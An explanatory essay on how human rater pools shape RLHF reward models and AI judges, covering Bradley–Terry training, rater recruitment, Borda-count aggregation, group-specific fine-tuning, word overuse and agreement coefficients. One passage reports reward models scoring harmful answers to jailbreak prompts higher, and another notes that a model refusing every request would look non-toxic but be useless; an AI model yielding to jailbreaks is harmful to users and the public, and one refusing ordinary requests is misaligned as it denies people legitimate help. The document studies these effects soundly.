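# How rater pools shape reward models and AI judges, and how to measure agreement between raters

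## From human comparisons to reward models and AI judges

Companies train and test language models partly with human judgments. They pay people, called raters, to compare or score a model's outputs, and the raters who contribute to a dataset are its rater pool. Developers use these judgments to build a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that compare or score outputs in place of human raters. A rater pool can be very small (about forty people for one well-known OpenAI model), even though the finished system answers everyone who uses it. So it matters who the raters were, how much they agreed with each other, and how their disagreements were handled.

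### One label, followed through

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One response offers comfort from the user's faith, and the other is secular and mentions that healing takes time. If a rater picks the secular one, the preference label records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Some interfaces collect more detail. Anthropic's early one, for example, had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces the rating to chosen and rejected before training.

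To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses, and A ≻ B means that a rater prefers A. The left side is the probability of that choice. The reward model r outputs a single score, r(x, A), for response A to prompt x. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

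Training adjusts r to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. For each label, the training program computes the loss, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and changes the model's parameters to reduce it. If the untrained reward model scores the religious response 0.2 points higher, our rater's choice of the secular response has a probability of 0.45, and the loss is about 0.80. Once the secular response scores one point higher, the loss is down to 0.31.

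The formula has no term for the rater. If 70% of a pool picks the secular response and 30% the religious one, the best-fitting lead is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The lead would be the same if every rater wavered and picked the secular response 70% of the time. Raters may also choose the religious response for different reasons, which a single label cannot distinguish. A rater who misread a response, and would change the choice on a second look, made an error. A rater who would choose differently next week gave an unstable answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) think such answers are common on questions of value, where people often respond without holding an opinion or form one on the spot. A rater who consistently prefers religious comfort has a taste that other people may reasonably not share.

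OpenAI used this procedure at full scale to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which is quicker than showing them pairs. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all based on one person's opinion. These pairs are closely related, and when the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass. They therefore had to keep all the pairs from a prompt together. They also dropped ties. To save money, they had only one rater label most comparisons, so most of the data had no second opinion from which to form a consensus label.

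After that the raters' part in training is over. The language model writes a response to one of about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this drives the language model towards odd text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had therefore already subtracted a penalty, so that the quantity to maximise is

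R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

where y is the response, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to it, ρ(y | x) is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets how much drifting away costs. InstructGPT used the same kind of penalty with β at 0.02. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. That doesn't make the question of who the raters are go away, as Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out.

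### Judges that work from a prompt, a rubric or examples

An AI judge doesn't need a large set of preference labels. Researchers give a capable language model a written standard and ask it to judge responses by that standard. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare pairs of responses on dimensions such as traditional versus secular values. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, GPT-4o matched the labels 85.8% of the time on that dimension and 78.3% of the time on another, self-expression versus economic and physical security. Both rates are respectable, but they measure agreement with whoever did the labelling.

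The verdicts can also feed back into the first route. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model applies written principles to pairs of responses and so produces the rankings that raters would otherwise supply. Coyne observes that the designers' preferences come in through the principles, but a word like "harmful" gets its working meaning from the judge's training data, a huge body of text written by people nobody selected.

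Rubrics are more explicit. The most heavily documented case is HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion describes something that a good response should contain or avoid. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and that the grader marks it as met or not met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) shows the grading step by step on the medical summaries that Google puts above its search results. The researchers sent GPT-4.1 a separate request for each criterion, 41,180 in total for 3,474 summaries, and compared the points earned with the points available.

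A physician who assigns seven points to advice to see a doctor and three to a clear explanation shapes every later score. To check the AI judge that applies these criteria, HealthBench includes 60,896 grades that physicians gave to model responses on 34 shared criteria. On the benchmark's own measure of agreement with those grades, GPT-4.1 reached .707 in *Does the Citation Matter?*, compared with .709 in the original HealthBench paper. But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) counts exactly two graders in 94.1% of cases, so when they disagree there is no majority for a judge to match. The grades also don't test the point values, because the physicians only marked criteria as met or not met.

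Developers can also teach a judge a standard through examples, either by putting labelled comparisons in its prompt or by training it on them. *ClinConsensus* uses a physician-supervised judge, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, alongside GPT-5.1. Ziegler and colleagues taught their human raters similarly, sending them written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves. This was only partly successful. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

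### Who the raters are

Published rater pools differ considerably in size and even more in how their members were recruited. The table compares InstructGPT's pool with the one Anthropic used in 2022, which the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes. It also includes two datasets built to broaden participation, PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta.

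| Pool | Raters | Where | Route in | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | mostly the US and Southeast Asia | Upwork and Scale AI, then a screening test | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | US | Mechanical Turk, later Upwork; no filter on agreement | *Decoding Alignment*; count from Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 1,500 | born in 75 countries | Prolific, with quotas by country and region | Kirk and colleagues |
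| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | a data-labelling platform, with training and attention tests | Zhang and colleagues |

OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how well these flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This partly substituted for hiring by demographic group, which OpenAI could not legally do. The researchers used their own judgement to make the final choice, with soft cut-offs at 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings and at six out of seven for the writing.

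The 75% agreement cut-off was high. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a candidate who judged just like a member of the team might still have fallen short. This comparison is weak evidence, because the tasks were different and the cut-off was soft. It also isn't obvious that screening made raters more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired without screening to test whether the results held for new raters, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test clearly favoured people who saw things as OpenAI's researchers did. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

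In 2022, Anthropic instead looked for prolific workers and didn't remove people for disagreeing. Its pool was still narrow. All of the raters lived in the United States, 68% were White, and over 70% had a degree.

The two broader datasets differ from both. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues gave raters no guidelines on what a good response is. Raters chose their own topics, often contentious ones, and scored several models' answers on a slider. The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and 33 further country studies add raters from elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the pool still skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset covering several countries, calls PRISM extremely Western.

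PRISM also has only one rater per prompt, so it can't be used to see directly where two people would disagree about the same pair. Zhang and colleagues had at least ten raters label each of 2,582 prompts, and two thirds of their comparisons are in languages other than English. They also balanced a subset of 2,215 raters on age, gender and ethnicity, but this subset is still far from a random sample of people in five countries, because everyone in it had signed up for paid labelling work.

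Public descriptions of rater pools for commercial models since then tend to be general. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 mentions data work platforms that engage and manage the workers, and lists the workers' tasks as choosing preferred outputs, evaluating outputs against various criteria, and probing for vulnerabilities. The Claude 4 documentation has a similar statement. Neither statement gives the pool's size, the workers' countries or the rule for selecting them. Lambert adds that laboratories normally keep detailed rater instructions private, and that contracts with data vendors often restrict what a buyer may release. Lambert's best examples of published human preference data for open-weight models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

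*PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, documents a quite different process. It names the contractor that supplied outside raters to work alongside consortium members, and describes the task-based test that candidates took. Raters also received individual feedback reports and attended group debriefings, which brought their readings of the guidelines into line. These steps will raise agreement, but they will also remove some differences that were not mistakes.

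### What raters are for

Whether any of these pools is good depends on its raters' role, which developers rarely state. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three accounts of that role.

The first is extension. Designers can't read every output, so raters stand in for them and should answer as the designers would. If the designers think a rater got one wrong, they can overrule the rater. The ideal pool consists of people who reproduce the designers' judgments, so it makes sense to drop raters who diverge, and the pool doesn't need to resemble the public.

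On the second account, raters supply evidence, and the ideal pool depends on what the evidence is about. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires raters who know about dosing, so a representative sample of the public would be a poor choice. Special knowledge mostly doesn't matter if the question is whether a community finds some song lyrics offensive. The developer then needs a representative sample of that community, or perhaps a few people who are unusually good at judging what others think.

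The third account gives raters authority. Their choices bind the developer because they are a randomly drawn, representative group, something like a small legislature. Coyne adds that the company must also consent. Coyne's example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne grants that the question has a factual answer, but thinks that declining raises a question of democratic legitimacy that the company shouldn't settle alone.

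A pool of this kind could contain the same people as a good opinion poll, but they would have a different role. Designers who dislike the result can justifiably set it aside in favor of a better survey if the raters were only evidence about public opinion, but not if the raters had authority.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, chiefly because of the screening and because Ouyang and colleagues write that they are aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. This seems mostly right but slightly oversimplified, because in the same passage they also name the preferences of the raters and of OpenAI's customers as influences, and they don't claim that any of these is the right source. Coyne does note that asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they can recognise fits evidence better than extension. Anthropic's 2022 pool counts as evidence, since the company let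 workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. HealthBench's physicians also fit there, as experts on facts, and PRISM fits as evidence about what people prefer. PRISM doesn't count as authority, because its raters came from a crowdwork site and no developer had agreed to follow them.

The choice of account also determines how to treat raters' tastes. Under extension, a steady preference for religious comfort that the designers don't share is another deviation to train away. If the ratings are instead a poll of the community, that preference is part of the result, and screening raters for agreement with the designers would remove it. Coyne therefore recommends having experts judge factual accuracy and representative samples judge offensiveness, while the company's own preferences decide matters of style such as tone. This costs more than having one pool judge everything. Someone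 must also still decide how much accuracy should count against offensiveness in the final score, and Coyne concedes that this decision raises the choice between the three accounts again.

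## How raters' tastes enter a reward model

Training looks for the scores that best fit all the labels together, regardless of who gave them. The calculation is the same whether a developer regards its raters as stand-ins for the designers, as sources of evidence, or as a small legislature.

### What a mixed pool teaches

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and suppose that a fraction p of the labels favour A. If d is the score gap r(x, A) − r(x, B), the average loss per label is

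L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The first term comes from the labels that favour A and the second from those that favour B. The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives

d = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A flexible enough reward model trained on enough labels therefore reproduces the pool's split on that pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on calibrating AI judges, defines a population's preference as the average of each person's probability of choosing a response. For a pool of two groups, this gives p = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂, where w is group 1's share of the labels.

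In the earlier example of the grieving user, A is the secular response and B is the religious one. Group 1 picks A with probability 0.9 and group 2 with probability 0.2.

| Labels from group 1 / group 2 | p | Score gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 30% / 70% | 0.41 | −0.36 |

Each group's tastes are the same in every row, so only the share of raters recruited from each group determines which response scores higher. The higher-scoring response changes when group 1's share falls below three sevenths, or about 43%. The gap from a mixed pool matches neither group's, since group 1 alone would produce a gap of 2.20 and group 2 alone a gap of −1.39.

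A group's influence on the reward model depends on its share of the labels, so a few prolific raters can outweigh many occasional ones. The model averages raters' preferences even when each pair has only one label, as most of InstructGPT's did. In that case, it averages over similar prompts and responses instead of over repeated votes on the same pair.

### Why a small pool is risky

If a developer recruits only a few people, the mix of tastes in the pool is partly luck. Suppose that 60% of a population consistently prefers the secular response and that a developer draws five people at random. The pool has a majority for the religious response whenever two or fewer of the five belong to the 60%. The chance of this is

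0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.317

or about 32%. With 41 raters, roughly the size of InstructGPT's pool, it is still about 10%. And a pool has to settle many such questions at once. If ten unrelated tastes each divide the population 60 to 40, a random pool of 41 people will get at least one of them backwards nearly two times in three.

Asking the same people for more labels doesn't fix this. *Judging with Confidence* gives the variance of the estimated share as p(1 − p)/m for m labels, but this assumes that each label comes from a freshly drawn rater. If m raters each give k labels on pairs that turn on the same taste, the variance has two parts:

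V/m + N/(mk)

V measures how much raters differ from one another, and N measures how much each rater's own labels vary. Collecting more labels per person reduces only the error from N. In a population split evenly between the two groups above, V is 0.1225 and N is 0.125. An estimate from forty raters giving one label each would typically miss the true 55% by 7.9 percentage points. If the same forty people gave a hundred labels each, the typical miss would fall to 5.6 points, and no number of further labels from them could bring it below 5.5. Collecting the same 4,000 labels from 4,000 different people would reduce it to 0.8. This also limits how well a reward model can predict new raters, however large its dataset.

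These figures are a best case because they assume raters are drawn at random. InstructGPT's developers screened their raters, so the pool could lean one way because of the screening as well as by chance.

A reversed taste can be hard to notice in aggregate results. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares pairs of rater pools that labelled the same items. The pools' majority labels differed substantially but ranked six models identically. Much of this stability came from having only six models to rank. The same amount of label change would alter a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86. A reward model is more vulnerable to these differences than a leaderboard because it learns from the individual labels.

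### How training turns a small gap into a habit

A score gap of 0.20 looks harmless, and it would be if the language model simply copied the pool and gave the secular response 55% of the time. But training pushes the model towards whatever scores higher, and only the drift penalty from the previous section holds it back. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the well-known solution to this trade-off:

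π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here ρ(y | x) is again the original model's probability of giving response y, π* is the probability after ideal training, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we divide the formula for A by the formula for B, Z(x) cancels, so the odds of A against B after ideal training are the original odds multiplied by exp(d/β).

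Suppose the original model gave the two responses equally often. With a gap of 0.20 and β at 1, the trained model gives the secular response 55% of the time, the same share as in the pool. With β at 0.1, it does so 88% of the time. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds in favor of the secular response are about 23,000 to one. Even if the original model had given the religious response 99% of the time, those odds would still be about 230 to one.

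This step makes the pool's composition matter more. With β at 0.1, switching from the evenly split pool to the 30/70 pool lowers the probability of the secular response from 88% to under 3%, although p changes by only 14 points. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same effect, because it fits the same gaps and builds β into the fit.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Developers usually stop earlier, and a real response's score also depends on its length, accuracy and other qualities, so the odds on a real question of taste are unlikely to reach 23,000 to one. However, a reward model that is overconfident about disputed pairs would make the sharpening worse. In either case, the trained model's responses can end up far more uniform than the raters' preferences.

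### Several responses and the Borda count

With only two responses on offer, the pooled score favours whichever the majority of labels favours. With more than two, the outcome is less obvious. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked it out for what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. They proved that standard Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count:

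BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a ≻ b)

The sum runs over the n available responses b, and P(a ≻ b) is the share of labels that would favour a over b. The Borda count takes its name from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. In a small simulation, the scores from ordinary training followed the Borda count closely.

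Borda counting does not account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Low-income customers may then miss information that would let them afford college, just so that the majority has a little less to read.

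Suppose 80% of users prefer the answer without the grant by one point of benefit, and 20% prefer the answer with it by ten. On average, the answer with the grant is better by 1.2 points. If the 20% preferred it by only two points, the answer without the grant would be better by 0.4 points on average. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, both populations produce the same labels, so no method can use anonymous comparisons to tell the two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to raters who choose probabilistically, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

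They also show that the Borda count can favor a response that few people love. Suppose three equally common types of user rate short, medium and long summaries. One type gives them 0, 1 and 4, another gives 4, 1 and 0, and the last gives 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But if each type chooses between pairs of summaries according to the Bradley–Terry model, medium beats each of the others about 50.3% of the time, so it has the highest Borda count.

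The result can even depend on which responses the developer puts in the comparisons. In another of their examples, two equally common types give three responses these values:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, pooled training ranks response 2 first. At 4%, it ranks response 1 first, because response 1 does better against response 3 than response 2 does. The raters and their tastes are the same in both cases, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help. The margins are tiny, so the example shows that the mix of sampled alternatives can change the ranking but provides little evidence of how often it does.

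Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each political group ranked it only second or third, while the average put "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how the alternatives were sampled changed the Borda winner. However, the researchers had to use a model of choice to estimate how strongly each group felt, and they picked the question to illustrate the point.

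Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, despite hidden differences, pooled training ranks responses by their average value if deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response (plus a mild technical condition). Random mistakes that affect all responses alike roughly meet these conditions, and they mostly shrink the gaps between scores. A taste for religious comfort doesn't meet them, because it predictably raises the scores of some responses and lowers those of others.

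Whether the average is the better target is also debatable. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is, because any other weighting they allow would count some people more than others. But an average of benefits gives more influence to people who feel more strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits how far one person with intense preferences can move the result, but it allows tactical answers. For example, a rater who likes A best and sees B as its main rival can help A by claiming to prefer a poor response over B.

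Raters' instructions can be hidden context too. In Anthropic's 2022 data, raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then used them to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. They also trained a version that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is good evidence that pooling blends incompatible standards, though these standards came from the researchers' instructions, not the raters' tastes.

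To recover the tastes themselves, a developer needs more detailed records. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, note that reward modelling and DPO both often assume that all raters have the same preferences and rely on two-way comparisons. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), such comparisons can't reveal the mixture of preferences in a pool, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Knowing which labels came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much raters differ, and then approximately correct DPO for those differences. Their exact correction needs a label from every type of rater on every pair of responses, and it can use only the pairs on which all types agree.

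### Training on different groups' ratings

If the formulas are right, models trained on different groups should behave differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany. Each rater scored five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts were about gender, and the responses came from a chatbot without safety filtering, which was sometimes given an instruction such as "answer as a believer in patriarchy". On average, about three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

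Some of the differences were associated with raters' gender, race and politics. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's (an odds ratio of 0.82). The paper reports this as men rating responses "18% less toxic", but that doesn't mean their scores were 18% lower. Black raters' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% above White raters', and conservatives' odds were 27% above liberals'.

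The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberal raters' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservative raters' feedback, and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black raters' feedback. Training on women's feedback led to toxicity scores 3.4 points lower than training on men's. Training on emotional awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity, and training on toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

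The scores came from an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rated toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent. Two experts checked 50 responses, with average agreement of 85%. The experiment supports the claim that a rater pool measurably affects a model, but because the raters never scored the new models' output, it doesn't show whether any group got a model it liked better. Black raters had recognised emotional awareness more readily than White raters had. A model trained on Black raters' ratings may well write responses that they would call emotionally aware and GPT-4o-mini would not.

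The same problem affects the comparisons of training methods, in which Ali and colleagues measured success by how far toxicity fell.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
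| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping all ratings works about 53% better than majority voting, and that disagreement therefore carries useful information. Part of this advantage probably comes from having more data. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, whereas the unanimous set can have contained only about 260 responses. Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer because both leave one label per response, and the average still did clearly better. With about three raters per response and five possible answers, the vote must often have ended in a tie, which the researchers broke at random. That may be why it did barely better than using a single rater. The two-point scale was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers made it from the five-point answers and discarded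 the neutral ones.

In a last comparison, they trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. DPO lowered toxicity more, by 0.243, when trained on toxicity alone.

A model can produce less toxic output without matching its raters' tastes any better. A model that declined every request would score close to zero for toxicity, but most people would find it useless. If men tolerate harsher language than women, a model that matched male raters perfectly should score as more toxic on GPT-4o-mini's scale. Finding out which method best preserves raters' tastes would require showing the outputs to raters from each group, preferably ones whose labels were not used in training.

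### Overused words

Word choice is easier to measure, because counting words doesn't require an AI judge. Language models are notorious for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". One popular explanation is that companies hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where these words are supposedly more common, and that training passed the raters' taste on to the models everyone else uses.

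Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had also become much more frequent in scientific abstracts. They found no support for the idea that these words came from a particular national variety of English, because the words weren't especially common in any variety they examined. However, most of those samples contained only about a million words, which is small for counting rare words.

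Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall, but raters disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", possibly because they had already learned to associate it with AI. Juzek and Ward acknowledge a weakness in the test, which is that they had ChatGPT force the words into the text, and this can make an abstract worse for other reasons.

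Juzek and Ward (2025) improved the design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had the base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts. Only Instruct had been trained on human preferences. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in Instruct, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. Instruct had also received other training, such as practice in following instructions, so these counts alone don't prove that raters were responsible.

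For the rating experiment, the researchers had Instruct write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and scored every version by how many of the model's favoured words it contained. They discarded versions with "delve" and other notorious words, then chose 30 pairs with similar content and length but very different scores. To resemble the workforce companies often hire, they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After removing inattentive and hasty raters, they kept 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

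This preference is small, but training could amplify it. By the earlier formulas, a 52.4% share corresponds to a score gap of about 0.10, which ideal training with β at 0.02 would turn into odds of roughly 120 to one. Juzek and Ward suggest much the same mechanism, in which preferences too slight to notice become entrenched at scale.

The statistical evidence is weak because of the same small-pool problem. The test that Juzek and Ward rely on treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, but they came from about 213 people and 30 pairs of abstracts. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs, and its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which researchers wouldn't normally call significant.

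The results for "nuanced" also fit the theory poorly. No word's use increased more between the two versions of Llama, yet in pairs where the high-scoring version contained it, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to raters, as "delve" had. If so, Meta's raters could still have liked the word earlier, but Llama's use of it could equally well have come from somewhere else.

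The experiment shows at most that people resembling some commercial raters may slightly favour such words. It can't show that commercial raters did so, because companies don't publish who those raters were or what they chose. Juzek and Ward also didn't train a model on the labels they collected, which would have tested whether such a small preference leads to large overuse. They paid about $15 an hour, while many commercial raters reportedly work for less and under more pressure.

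Even if commercial raters did favour these words, their labels may have been closer to mistakes than to expressions of taste. A hurried rater may take an impressive word as a sign of quality but choose differently after a careful read. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, dialect, location or the task itself explains the choices. Giving the same pairs to raters in other countries, and giving some of them more time to read, would help separate these explanations.

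## Measuring agreement on choices: percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement between raters who judge the same pairs of responses is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same answer. Most papers add a chance-corrected coefficient, which discounts the agreement that raters would reach by labelling at random with their usual frequencies. The various coefficients usually give similar results for ordinary preference labels, but they can differ widely when one answer dominates, as it often does with safety flags.

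### Percent agreement

Percent agreement, or observed agreement, is

Ao = (items on which both raters gave the same answer) / (all items)

Percent agreement makes no assumption about chance, and it is the right figure for finding out how often a second rater would confirm a label. But it is hard to compare across studies, for two reasons given in Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008). One is that agreement by chance depends on the number of options. Raters who guess between two responses agree half the time, while raters who guess among four agree a quarter of the time.

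The other is that one label may be much more common than the rest. Suppose two raters call 95% of sentences statements and 5% questions, without reading any of them. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the sentences, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

### Two raters: Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is the share of the possible agreement above chance that two raters achieved:

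κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ae is the agreement expected by chance. With two options, if rater 1 picks the first option with frequency q₁ and rater 2 with frequency q₂,

Ae = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so chance agreement, Ae, is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

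Kappa suits two particular raters who label the same items independently and choose exactly one option each time. It treats all disagreements as equally bad. It estimates chance agreement from how often each rater chooses each option, whereas an older coefficient, Scott's pi, pools the two raters' frequencies. In the example, pi is 0.34, so the choice of coefficient makes little difference. But the two have different uses. If one stock analyst mostly recommends buying and another mostly recommends selling, kappa partly discounts their disagreements because people with such different habits would seldom agree by chance, while pi does not make this allowance.

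Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled version when a small sample labelled by two raters is used to estimate the reliability of a large dataset in which most items have one label. Preference datasets are often like this. A different rater could have labelled any given pair, so differences in raters' habits make the labels less reproducible, and the agreement measure should reflect them.

### Several raters: Fleiss's kappa

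With three or more raters, some may agree on an item while others don't. Fleiss's kappa therefore counts pairs of raters. If n raters label an item and nₖ of them choose option k, agreement on that item is

Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / ( n(n − 1) )

If three raters split two to one on an item, agreement on that item is one third, because one of the three possible pairs agrees. Ao is the average of these values over all items. Chance agreement is Ae = Σ pₖ², where pₖ is option k's share of all the labels. The formula for kappa stays the same.

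Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, which has caused decades of confusion. The formula doesn't use the raters' identities, so different people can label different items, as they usually do on crowdwork sites. However, each item needs the same number of labels, and all disagreements still count equally. Fleiss' kappa also can't take strongly negative values. With three raters and two options, at least one of the three pairs of raters must agree on every item, so observed agreement can't fall below a third.

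### Missing labels: Krippendorff's alpha

Real datasets have gaps, and Krippendorff's alpha can use whatever labels there are. It works with disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item, and De is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The table below shows three raters' labels for five pairs of responses. Rater 3 skipped pair 4.

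| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | B | B |
| 4 | B | B | – |
| 5 | A | B | A |

There are 14 labels, seven for A and seven for B. (A pair with only one label would drop out, since there would be nothing to compare it with.) For each pair, we count how often one label meets a different one, taking every combination in both directions, and divide by the number of labels on that pair minus one. The division stops pairs with many labels from counting too heavily. In pair 2, the single B meets two As, which makes four mismatches in both directions. Dividing by two gives 2. Pair 5 also gives 2, and the rest give 0. So

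Do = (2 + 2) / 14 = 0.286

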